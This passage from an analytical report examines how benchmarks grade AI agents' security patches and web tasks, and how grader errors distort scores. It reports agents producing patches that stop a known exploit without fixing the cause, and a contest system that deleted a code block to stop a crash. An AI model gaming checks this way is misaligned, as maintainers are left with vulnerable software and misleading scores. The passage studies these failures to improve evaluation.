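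In 2025, Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws (52%). In early 2026, the ten combinations tested repaired between about 36 (57%) and about 45 (71%). Team Atlanta calls this progress "amazingly fast", but the gain over 2025 was only about three flaws for the weakest combination and twelve for the best. The larger gain compares one combination from 2025 with the best of ten from 2026, and since each combination ran only once, the top result is probably due in part to luck.

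The study also shows what happens when people, rather than software, have the last word on the same patches. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, about 62% were correct in 2025 and about 80% for the best combinations of 2026. Dividing the number of correct repairs by these rates gives the approximate number that passed the automatic checks:

$$\frac{33}{0.62} \approx 53 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{45}{0.80} \approx 56.$$

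Over the year, agents improved mostly in how often an accepted patch was correct. If only automatic checks had been used, the score would have risen only from about 84% to 89%.

Only about 60% of the accepted patches from the weakest combination of 2026 were correct, so roughly 60 of the 63 must have passed the automatic checks, more than for the best combination. These figures are rounded, and the lowest count and the lowest rate may come from different combinations. If they come from the same one, a leaderboard based on automatic checks would have ranked the weakest combination above the best.

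General coding agents had not clearly become more accurate than the contest's specialised systems, judging by the share of accepted patches that were wrong. Shen and colleagues report that the 2025 study found 16% to 38% of accepted patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code were wrong. Claude Code's rate was 38%, so the 16% is presumably Team Atlanta's. That is slightly lower than the 20% for the best general agents in 2026, although a system can also lower its error rate by submitting fewer patches.

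### How the check changes the curve

| Tasks and check | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench: the patch compiles and stops one known input | 34.0% | 97.3% |
| AIxCC crashes: the patch also passes the project's tests | about 84% | about 89% |
| AIxCC crashes: people also judge the patch correct | 52% | about 71% |

Adding checks to a benchmark lowers the score for the same patches, because an extra check can only reject patches that the earlier ones accepted. In Team Atlanta's study, the drop was about 18 points for the best agents of early 2026. On Shen and colleagues' own benchmark, the three best agents stop more than 97% of the original crashes, but only about half of the tasks remain solved after further tests of security and normal behaviour.

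Scores also rose more slowly under hand review, a strict check, than on SEC-bench (19 points against 63), but the check is only one of the differences between the two series. SEC-bench's first score was low partly because of badly formatted patches, and its last result comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out months after Team Atlanta's test. On the 63 crashes, the strict score rose faster than the lenient one, because the lenient one was already near its maximum in 2025.

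The slower curve is still the better guide to how much repair work an agent could take over, since a maintainer who accepts a wrong patch still has a vulnerable or broken program. The curve ends in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol might do much better than 71% on the same crashes, but someone would have to read its patches to find out, because the usual automatic checks aren't enough to show it.

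## How web tasks are built and graded

Repair scores fell when people reviewed the patches by hand, because they rejected some that software had accepted. On WebArena, manual review has mostly raised scores, because reviewers found that agents had completed some of the tasks the grader marked as failed. But most of these reviewers checked only failed attempts, so they could not find tasks the grader had wrongly marked as passed.

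### From a copied website to 812 tasks

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's websites from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. The shop offers about 90,000 products, the forum has 127,390 posts, and the code-hosting site, a copy of GitLab, has 300 projects. WebArena also includes an administration panel for an online shop, a map of the northeastern United States and an offline copy of Wikipedia. The agent starts each task logged in as a particular user. On the shopping site, this user is a customer with more than 35 past orders, so a question about when "I" last bought shampoo has a definite answer.

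Each site comes as a Docker image, a package of the site's code, database and other software it needs. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running copy and starts a fresh one from the image, which takes a few seconds to a minute. Without resets, an agent told to delete a review might find that the previous agent had already deleted it.

Zhou and colleagues don't ask for a reset after every task, because many tasks only read data, so one task may affect another. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested agents on 165 of the WebArena tasks and found at least one that may have started from the state left by the previous attempt. WebArena-Pro, a newer benchmark by Kerboua and colleagues, runs each task in isolation.

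The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are instructions with blanks. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site that is identical to the user's account on another, and each choice of sites gives a new task. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires copying one GitLab project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires finding and copying a series of them. GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues compared.

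Every task also needs a rule for success. For questions, two people independently wrote the answer and a third settled any disagreement. For the other tasks, three of the researchers programmed the checks, which required them to carry out each task in full and inspect the pages along the way.

### One lookup and its grader

One WebArena task asks for the name and email address of the customer whose phone number is 8015551212. The agent has to find the shop's customer records, look up the number and reply in text. The grader passes any answer that contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", whatever else it contains.

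An agent that replies "Miller, Sean (sean@gmail.com)" has found the right customer, but the grader rejects the answer because it doesn't contain the string "Sean Miller". If another agent can't find the phone number and pastes the entire customer list into its answer, the grader accepts it because the list includes the correct name and email address, even though the user still doesn't know which customer has that number.

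WebArena uses several kinds of check, and each can go wrong in a different way. The errors in this table are hypothetical, but they follow from the rules Zhou and colleagues describe.

| Check | Example task | Correct attempt it could reject | Wrong attempt it could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer must be identical to the reference | Name the customer with the most cancellations | "The customer is Samantha Jones" | "Samantha Jones", as a guess |
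| Answer must contain certain text | Find a customer's name and email | "Miller, Sean" | The whole customer list |
| A model compares the meanings | Compare walking and driving times | Right times in wording that the model misreads | Wrong times that the model takes for the right ones |
| Final address must match | Open the merge requests assigned to me | The same list under a slightly different address | The right page, reached by chance |
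| A program inspects the site | Post a question about needing a car in New York | The same question in other words | A post that contains the key words but asks something else |

The model judge in the third row was originally GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues prompted it to act as if helping a teacher grade a student's answer, and an answer it calls "partially correct" scores zero. They tested it on 900 dates and 900 lengths of time written in different formats, and it made no mistakes. They also compared 40 of its verdicts with their own and found one disagreement. Of the 82 tasks that use the judge, 49 involve only a date or a length of time. There is less evidence about its accuracy on the other 33, because most of the testing concerned date and time formats.

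In real attempts, graders have failed correct answers and passed incorrect ones. In one forum task, an agent correctly listed the five posts among the top ten that recommended a single book, but the grader still recorded a failure. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation of the repaired benchmark, describes a task that requires the agent to retrieve data. If the agent misunderstands the task and only opens the right page, the original grader still passes it because it checks only the page.

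### How many recorded failures are wrong

The book-list example comes from a July 2026 audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected public records of 150 attempts graded as failures on five benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and checked whether each agent had really failed. They concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken, so the agent had no fair chance. One OSWorld task, for example, was a question about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

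| Benchmark | Recorded failures checked | Task done but rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench (live websites) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |

The WebArena error rate is based on five wrong verdicts in 23 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42%, so the audit can't show that WebArena's grader is worse than OSWorld's. In all five cases, the text comparison rejected a correct answer. WorkArena's grader checks specific records and fields in the software's database, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts from it.

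Reviewers can disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, labelled all 150 attempts. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every attempt on which the models disagreed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104. One group thought 20.2% of the recorded failures in this set were wrong, compared with 13.5% for the other group and 7.7% for Claude. The set was deliberately difficult, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary attempts.

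Gan and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on WebArena-Lite, the 165-task selection from WebArena. They used four set-ups, with limits of 15 or 25 actions. People then reviewed every recorded failure and changed it to a success only if the pages and records showed that the agent had met the request. These corrections raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the set-up. In the set-up with the highest success rate, it rose from 30.9% to 38.2%.

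Across the four set-ups, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 recorded failures, or about 10%. Typical cases were right answers in an unexpected format, successful changes to a site that the final check missed, and valid results followed by a badly formed last action. The reviewers left other near-misses as failures. For example, one agent that had to produce a sales report for February entered the correct dates but never ran the report.

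The largest collection of human verdicts is the older *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025), in which an expert reviewed each of 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models, on five web benchmarks. Lù and Kazemnejad found that rule-based graders tend to underreport success. Dong and colleagues took their WebArena attempts from this collection, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

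Neither Gan's team nor Dong's looked at recorded successes, so their work doesn't measure false passes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both false passes and missed successes. It found that 79.0% of the WebArena attempts that the rule-based grader accepted were real successes, so about one pass in five was false. The grader also accepted only 53.8% of the real successes. Both errors were therefore common for the agents in that comparison, but the grader wrongly rejected more attempts than it wrongly accepted.

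### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Let $p$ be the true success rate, the share of tasks that the agent really completes. Let $f$ be the false-fail rate, the share of real successes that the grader rejects, and $g$ the false-pass rate, the share of real failures that it accepts. The observed success rate is then

$$q = p(1-f) + (1-p)\,g .$$

If an agent completes 60% of tasks and the grader has a false-fail rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 5%, the agent's score is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 56\%$. The first term counts the successes that the grader accepts, and the second counts the false passes.

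The 21.7% from the WebArena audit is not $f$. It is a share of recorded failures, whereas $f$ is a share of real successes. It can still correct a score directly if we know how many failures the grader recorded. WebTactix scored 74.3%, so its grader recorded failures on 25.7% of tasks. If 21.7% of those were wrong, the score would gain

$$0.217 \times 25.7 \approx 5.6 \text{ points},$$

which would bring it to 79.9%. The false-fail rate would then be $5.6/79.9$, or about 7%. With the audit's interval of 10% to 42%, the gain could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 11 points.

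This calculation assumes that every recorded success was real. If 7.5% of WebTactix's passes were false, the 5.6-point gain would disappear. If 21% were false, as in Xue and colleagues' figures for WebArena, the corrected score would be about 64%, ten points below the published one. We therefore can't tell from an audit of failures alone whether the published score is too low or too high.

There is also little reason to expect the same error rates for newer agents. The audited WebArena attempts come from a collection published in April 2025, and WebTactix is from early 2026. Even with the same grader, the share of recorded failures that are wrong depends on how good the agent is. If a grader wrongly fails 7% of successful attempts and never passes a failed one, fewer than 2% of recorded failures are wrong for an agent that completes 20% of tasks, compared with about 22% for an agent that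 completes 80%. The share rises because there are more successes to reject and fewer real failures.

If we assume instead that the false-fail rate stays constant, the corrections are quite different. The table applies four findings to the 74.3% score, again assuming no false passes.

| What carries over to the newer agent | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 10% of recorded failures are wrong (Gan and colleagues) | 76.9% |
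| 21.7% of recorded failures are wrong (Dong and colleagues) | 79.9% |
| 19.7% of real successes get rejected (Gan and colleagues) | 92.5% |
| 46.2% of real successes get rejected (Xue and colleagues) | Above 100% |

The 76.9% and the 92.5% come from the same 47 overturned verdicts, which are 19.7% of the 239 successes the reviewers counted. The last row can't be right for WebTactix. If a grader rejected 46.2% of real successes, an agent that completed every task would score only 53.8%. False passes couldn't raise that score, because the agent would have no failures to pass.

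WebTactix must therefore have had a much lower false-fail rate than the agents behind Xue and colleagues' figures. One likely reason is that teams near the top of the leaderboard have learned what the grader accepts. Some specify the answer format in the agent's prompt, and a team that studies its failures will soon notice correct answers that were rejected for their format. Part of the rise in WebArena scores may then come from agents giving the same answers in a format the grader accepts.

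The human baseline of 78.24% could also change. If the same graders judged the students and wrongly marked 21.7% of their failures too, the students' score would rise by 4.7 points to about 83%. WebTactix would still be about three points behind, compared with four before. But half of the students' failures were misreadings or incomplete work, and Zhou and colleagues describe the rest as more serious cases in which the student did something off-target. Few of these failures are therefore likely to be grading errors, so the students' score may hardly change. Correcting only the agent's score would then bring WebTactix level with the students or put it ahead.

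### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified*, the most thorough repair so far, audited all 812 tasks. It rewrote ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers and replaced the text comparison. The agent must now return its answer in fixed fields that state what kind of task it carried out, whether it succeeded and what data it found.

ServiceNow illustrates this with a request for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. An agent may write "Jan", "Feb" and "March" in the same answer. The grader converts these to full month names before comparing the counts with the stored ones, so no model judge is needed. The fields also help prevent false passes, because an agent that only opens the right page has to label its work as navigation, and the grader rejects this if the task was to retrieve data.

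For tasks that change a site or end on a particular page, the new grader reads a log of the requests the browser sent to the server. It can do this after the sites have been shut down, so anyone with the logs can regrade an old run. On the one baseline agent the developers tested, the repairs reduced false fails "by approximately 11%". This could mean 11% of the false fails, which would leave most of them in place, or 11 percentage points, which would be a large improvement.

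Grading an agent by its browser requests restricts how it can complete a task, which WebArena was meant to avoid. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can work through a site's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. Such an agent may make the right change without sending the browser request that the grader checks for. Its developers therefore kept WebArena Verified's clearer instructions but returned to the original outcome checks for many tasks. Their main comparison covers 581 tasks, each on a single site.

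Other teams also use different task sets and graders. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of the 812 tasks, because its developers couldn't download the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 need. In *Surfer 2* (2025), five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether an answer is correct. NEC and the developers of Qwen-UI-Agent made corrections by hand. All of these teams report percentages on WebArena or its repaired version, but a difference of a few points between two teams' scores may come from the graders.

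### When the website is real

Self-hosted sites make automatic grading possible because the tester knows what is in the database, but they are more orderly than the live web. In *WAREX*, Kara simulated common website failures on WebArena and two other benchmarks, and success rates dropped significantly. On live sites, such failures occur in normal use. A product sells out, a page moves, or the site flags the visitor as a robot and shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. All five wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found on AssistantBench came from tasks broken in this way, by unresponsive search engines and CAPTCHAs.

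To measure how quickly live tasks go out of date, Xue and colleagues checked 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks. They found that 47% either no longer worked or had a reference solution that no longer matched the site. For their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, they kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. These exclusions made the test fairer, but strong bot protection is an obstacle that users of these agents will meet, and the benchmark no longer tests it.

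Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they doubted the scores on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark on which some developers were reporting success rates close to 90%. A language model generated many of WebVoyager's tasks. To see how much browsing these tasks required, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. It never clicked a filter or filled in a form on the site itself. The agent completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks and only 3% of the hardest ones.

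In the main experiment, six agents from 2024 and early 2025 attempted all 300 tasks. Each agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged each of the 1,800 attempts, and a third decided when they disagreed.

OpenAI's Operator did best, with 61%, though OpenAI had reported 87% for it on WebVoyager. Of the other five agents, only Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 also clearly beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The remaining three did no better than SeeAct. Xue and colleagues concluded that the field had been too optimistic about its recent progress.

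These results are out of date as a measure of agents, because several generations of models have appeared since. They also don't show how much of Operator's 26-point drop came from the harder tasks, the ban on Google, or the use of human graders. But the simple search agent's result shows that a high WebVoyager score was possible with very little skill at using websites.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) keeps WebVoyager's general design but repairs its tasks. Two people reviewed all 643 original tasks, and the study found 11 kinds of problem in how teams word, run and grade them. More than 75 tasks contain dates that have since passed, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Testers move these dates forward by different amounts, and a task is harder when the agent has to click through eight months of a calendar instead of just going to the next page.

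Task wording also causes trouble for graders. One task tells the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although its author apparently wanted the agent only to find one. A strict grader would fail an agent that stops before payment, but a lenient one would pass it. The agent's location also matters because the sports site ESPN, for example, may show or hide whole sports on its front page depending on where the visitor is. Many published studies don't mention the country where they ran their agents.

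Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks. Each task specifies the website the agent must use, sets dates relative to the day of the test and has written criteria for success. People who graded the same attempts agreed 95.9% of the time. On these tasks, Operator scored 68.6%, about 18 points below the score OpenAI had reported. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com.

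Some of this drop comes from stricter rules and harder tasks, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI misreported its result. An agent that finds a suitable lasagna recipe on another website now fails, even though many users would be happy with it. Akkil and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that companies often restrict agents to approved sites. They also removed the tasks that a model could answer from memory, about 15% of the original set, such as one asking for the men's 100 metres world record.

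### Model judges on live sites

Few teams can afford thousands of human judgements for each new agent, so most use a model as the judge. Early model judges were unreliable. According to Akkil and colleagues, who cite Xue's team, the automatic methods used on WebVoyager disagree with people on 20% to 40% of attempts. Some of these judges are given only the last screenshot, so they miss the earlier steps. Others are given every screenshot at once, which can be more than the model can handle.

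Xue and colleagues designed a judge called WebJudge to deal with both problems. A model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it receives the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts about 85% of the time, and its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average.

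The average difference can be this small because false passes and false fails partly cancel out. Suppose the judge is wrong on 15% of real successes and also on 15% of real failures. The formula then becomes

$$q = 0.85\,p + 0.15\,(1-p) = 0.15 + 0.7\,p .$$

A judge with these error rates would give a score of 57.7% to an agent that completes 61% of tasks, and 36% to one that completes 30%, so a true gap of 31 points would shrink to about 22. An agent that completed every task would score 85%. The ranking would stay the same, as it largely did in Xue and colleagues' experiment, but progress would look slower, and the best agents' scores would be the most understated.

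WebJudge also ignores the agent's final written answer. Some agents don't provide one, and Xue and colleagues found that the answers often contained invented details that misled the judge. Ignoring them makes the comparison between agents fairer, but an agent asked for a price could visit the correct page, report the wrong number and still pass.

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer judge, NavEval, whose verdicts match people's about 90% of the time. Besides the actions and the last screenshot, it uses the addresses the agent visited and the requests the browser sent. These can show whether the agent applied a filter that isn't visible in the screenshot. NavEval was designed to judge navigation, so the benchmark has a separate set of 100 tasks in which the agent must also extract the right information from the page.

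## How a security patch is judged

A benchmark can only judge a security patch by running a series of checks, each of which catches some wrong patches and misses others, because there is no right answer to look up. WebArena's graders, by contrast, can look up the right answer in a database that the tester controls.

Each repair benchmark uses one or more of seven kinds of check. Checks at the bottom of the table generally catch more wrong patches than those at the top, but they also take more work to prepare.

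| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | The code is valid | Anything about how the program behaves |
| The original PoC no longer triggers the flaw | One known attack fails | Other inputs may reach the same flaw |
| Related crashing inputs fail too | Similar attacks fail | Attacks outside the sample, and damage to normal functions |
| The project's existing tests pass | The features they cover still work | The flaw itself, and any feature without a test |
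| The developers' new tests pass | The program does what they wanted in the cases they wrote down | Every other case |
| Output on harmless inputs matches a reference patch | Ordinary use gives the same results as a known fix | Inputs outside the sample, or a faulty reference patch |
| A person reviews the patch | An expert thinks the cause is gone and the functions are intact | The expert's own mistakes |

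### What each check can miss

Many benchmarks rely mainly on replaying the proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a repair of Python software as successful if the original exploit no longer works. They argue that this is closer to security practice than running ordinary tests, but they also list cases in which professional developers published an incomplete fix. PyYAML, a library that reads configuration files, needed a second fix because the first still let attackers run their own code. A grader that replayed only the first exploit would presumably have accepted the first fix.

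Some crashes also depend on timing, so a single replay without a crash is weak evidence that the patch works. Le, Shi and Xing therefore run every PoC ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026).

Testers can also search for other inputs that reach the same flaw, usually by fuzzing. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that keeps attacking a patch after accepting it. It bypassed an accepted patch in 41% of runs on 101 catalogued flaws in C, C++ and Java programs.

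The project's existing tests check whether the patch breaks something. They seldom exercise the flaw, since the developers might otherwise have noticed it, and a patch that changes nothing passes them all. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026) gives an example from JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks. Its protection against forged requests let through some requests that it should have blocked. GPT-5.4 mini found the right file and removed one exemption but left the one that attackers could use, and its patch passed every existing test.

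When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test that states what the program should now do. For *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 209 flaws with such tests from 20 open-source projects and ran three repair systems on them. Over 40% of the patches that stopped the proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit and passed the existing tests failed the new tests. Of the patches that also passed the new tests, over 70% did the same thing as the developers' own patches.

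A tester with a reference patch can also compare the two repaired programs on many inputs, which catches a different set of errors than the developers' tests do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 patches for ordinary software bugs, all of which had passed their benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' available tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Comparing outputs on generated inputs flagged 260 patches as suspicious, of which 215 had passed the developers' tests. The two checks overlapped on only 45 patches, and the other 23 that failed the developers' tests showed no difference in the comparison. So a patch that passes a check low in the table may still fail one above it.

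Human review comes last because a reviewer can reason about inputs that nobody has run. *SoK* (2026), the joint study of DARPA's contest, describes a patch that passed every automatic check but produced wrong colours at the edges of an image because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels needed for the conversion. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert judgement as usually reliable but too slow for the number of flaws waiting for repair. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes it as subjective and often inconsistent between reviewers.

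Wei and colleagues also tried two ways of judging a patch without running the program. One measured how similar the patch's text was to that of the developers' patch, and the other used a model as the judge. Neither worked well. A patch can closely resemble the right one and still leave the flaw open, and the model often missed basic errors in the code. The researchers therefore rely on running tests.

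### Two patches for one crash in PHP

A flaw in the programming language PHP shows how two patches can pass the same checks and still differ. PHP's `range()` function returns a list of evenly spaced values. It accepts numbers, letters and some mixtures, so `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one, even though the quotation marks make the zero text. In the faulty version, this call crashed PHP.

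PHP represents each type of value by a number. A decimal number has type 5 and text has type 6. Type 7 normally means an array (a list of values), but `range()` also uses it for a single digit in quotation marks, which could be either text or a number. Write $s$ and $e$ for the types of the start and end values. The faulty code treated the inputs as numbers only if

$$s + e < 12.$$

For a decimal number and ordinary text, the sum is 11, and the function correctly treats the values as numbers. For 9.9 and '0', the sum is $5 + 7 = 12$, so the function treats both values as text. It then tries to read 9.9 as the memory address of some text, and PHP crashes.

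The developers changed the condition to

$$s < 6 \quad\text{or}\quad e < 6,$$

which holds for 9.9 and '0', so the function takes the numeric route. An automatic repair tool produced a different patch. It left the faulty sum alone and added two checks just before the function reads the text. If either value isn't text, the function now stops with an error message.

Both patches build, stop the crash, and pass PHP's existing tests. The tool's patch stops the crash by returning an error message, which counts as a controlled exit. The developers' new test runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the printed result with the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The developers' patch passes this test, but the tool's patch fails because it returns an error.

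The tool's patch closes the security hole but removes a feature. Yu and colleagues say that a repair must also keep the program doing what its developers intended, in line with the usual definition of security repair. A benchmark that fails the patch for the lost feature could easily lead a reader to think that PHP was still open to attack.

### PatchBench: when the fix is far from the crash

The tool changed the lines where PHP crashed, while the developers corrected the earlier decision that sent the program there. Shen and colleagues found that agents often do what the tool did. The sanitizer's crash report includes a stack trace, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers fixed code outside the functions in this trace. In 64% of these tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the trace and still stopped the PoC.

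One such flaw was in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler is meant to pack the values for a function call into an array when there are 15 or more. In one situation it miscounted and left them unpacked. Another part of mruby then treated an ordinary value as the array and read the wrong memory. The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a check to the operation that crashed, so the same mistake could still cause a bad read in a similar array operation. If the first value was itself an array, the new check passed and the program used the wrong values without reporting an error.

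PatchBench consists of tasks in which this kind of shortcut should fail. Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in C and C++ projects. They ran each PoC and recorded two sets of functions. $F_p$ contains those in the call chain when the program first reaches the code that the developers later changed, and $F_c$ contains those in the call chain at the crash. They kept a flaw only if the developers' fix lay outside the crash trace and the two sets had limited overlap:

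$$\rho = \frac{|F_p \cap F_c|}{|F_p \cup F_c|} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the two chains contain eight different functions and share three, for example, $\rho$ is 0.375 and the flaw qualifies.

The team then moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model could not repeat a fix from its training data. They also checked every reference patch by hand, because some official fixes are wrong. For example, ARVO's recorded fix for one flaw in the graphics library Skia only changed how the test program interpreted its input, so the old PoC no longer caused a crash but the flaw was still there. The finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects.

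To grade patches, the team generated inputs with two kinds of fuzzing, each for ten minutes per task. One kind follows the path of the PoC and then branches off, and it produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. Ordinary fuzzing produced four. Let $P$ be the vulnerable program, $R$ the program with the reference patch and $P'$ the program with the agent's patch. As before, $\text{bad}(P,x)$ means that input $x$ triggers an error in $P$. The grader uses two sets of inputs:

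$$C = \{x : \text{bad}(P,x) \text{ and } \neg\,\text{bad}(R,x)\}, \qquad B = \{x : \neg\,\text{bad}(P,x) \text{ and } \neg\,\text{bad}(R,x)\}.$$

$C$ contains the attacks that the reference patch stops, including the original PoC, and $B$ contains harmless inputs. An agent's patch must pass both parts of the validation:

$$\text{security:}\quad \neg\,\text{bad}(P',x)\ \text{ for every } x \in C,$$

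$$\text{behaviour:}\quad \neg\,\text{bad}(P',x) \text{ and } P'(x) = R(x)\ \text{ for every } x \in B.$$

For the behaviour part, the patched program must also pass every project test that the reference version passes. The grader runs the reference version three times and ignores outputs that vary between runs.

The PHP example shows a gap in the output comparison. `range(9.9, '0')` crashes the vulnerable program, so it belongs to $C$, where an error message is good enough. The tool's patch could pass this comparison, so only a suitable project test would catch it.

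| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Passes security | Passes behaviour | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta's contest system) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
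| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 207 of the 213 tasks. In 33 of those, a related input still triggered the flaw. In a larger group of 48, the patch stopped every attack in the sample but changed the program's behaviour or failed a project test. That left 126 solved tasks.

Across all 11 agents, patches stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so a PoC-only grader would have made the average score 1.83 times as high. It would also have made some agents look much further apart than they were. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 18 points on the PoC check, yet Gemini solves four more of the 213 tasks. That difference could easily be luck, so the two are about equally good at this kind of repair.

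About half of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed validation had the same weakness as the mruby patch. The agent had added a local check or a larger buffer near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex resized one list just before the overflow, but the same bad values could still overflow other lists. Buttercup, another contest system, stopped a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

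Without the comparison of outputs, the share of tasks counted as solved would have been 8.1 points higher on average, and Codex would have been credited with 18 more tasks. Shen and colleagues read those 18 patches and judged all of them wrong. They also read patches that had passed the full validation and found that 7.1% of Codex's only partly fixed the cause. Deducting those would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

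We shouldn't apply the factor of 1.83 to security repair in general. Shen and colleagues chose flaws for which a patch at the crash site is likely to be wrong, and most SEC-bench tasks don't involve such flaws. In Team Atlanta's review of the contest crashes, about 80% of the best agents' accepted patches were correct, so the acceptance rate overstated their success by a factor of only 1.25. Team Atlanta also ran the projects' existing tests before accepting a patch, and these stricter criteria explain part of the difference.

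### Three Claude models on the same 112 bugs

PatchBench compares checks on patches from mostly recent models. Le and colleagues also show how the choice of check affects apparent progress. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 C, C++, Go and Rust projects, using only bugs for which the developers had added or substantially changed a test when fixing them. They ran three Claude models in the OpenCode scaffold with the same instructions.

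| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes developers' new tests | Stops the PoC but fails the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

Each row covers one set of patches, so the gap between its columns comes entirely from the checks. The gap was largest for C and C++, where Sonnet 4.0 stopped the PoC in 23 of 25 bugs but passed the developers' tests in only nine. The models score almost the same on the existing tests, with the newer two doing slightly worse than the oldest.

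Le and colleagues report that the score on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points, more than the 12.5-point rise in the PoC score. They nevertheless conclude that results on the developers' tests improve "much more slowly" than results on the PoC.

Their conclusion does hold if we measure progress by the percentage drop in failures. Between the oldest and newest model, the number of bugs in which the PoC still worked fell from 25 to 11, or 56%. The number that failed the developers' tests fell from 63 to 44, or 30%. But each model had only one run per bug, and the two gains differ by only five bugs, so we can't tell from these data which score is improving faster.

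PatchBench allows a similar comparison because Shen and colleagues used OpenHands to run two models from each of three companies, an older or weaker one and a stronger one.

| Change of model | Gain on the PoC check | Gain on the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (PatchBench) | 1.9 points | 15.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (PatchBench) | 7.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash (PatchBench) | 20.2 points | 12.6 points |
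| Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 (Le and colleagues) | 12.5 points | 16.9 points |

The two GPT models score almost the same on the PoC check, although the newer one solves 34 more tasks, because scores on this lenient check were already near the maximum, as with the contest crashes. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped only 57.7% of the PoCs, and in the comparison that includes it, the PoC check shows the larger gain. A lenient check can therefore make progress look fast while scores are low, then show little of it as they approach 100%.

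### How accepted patches go wrong

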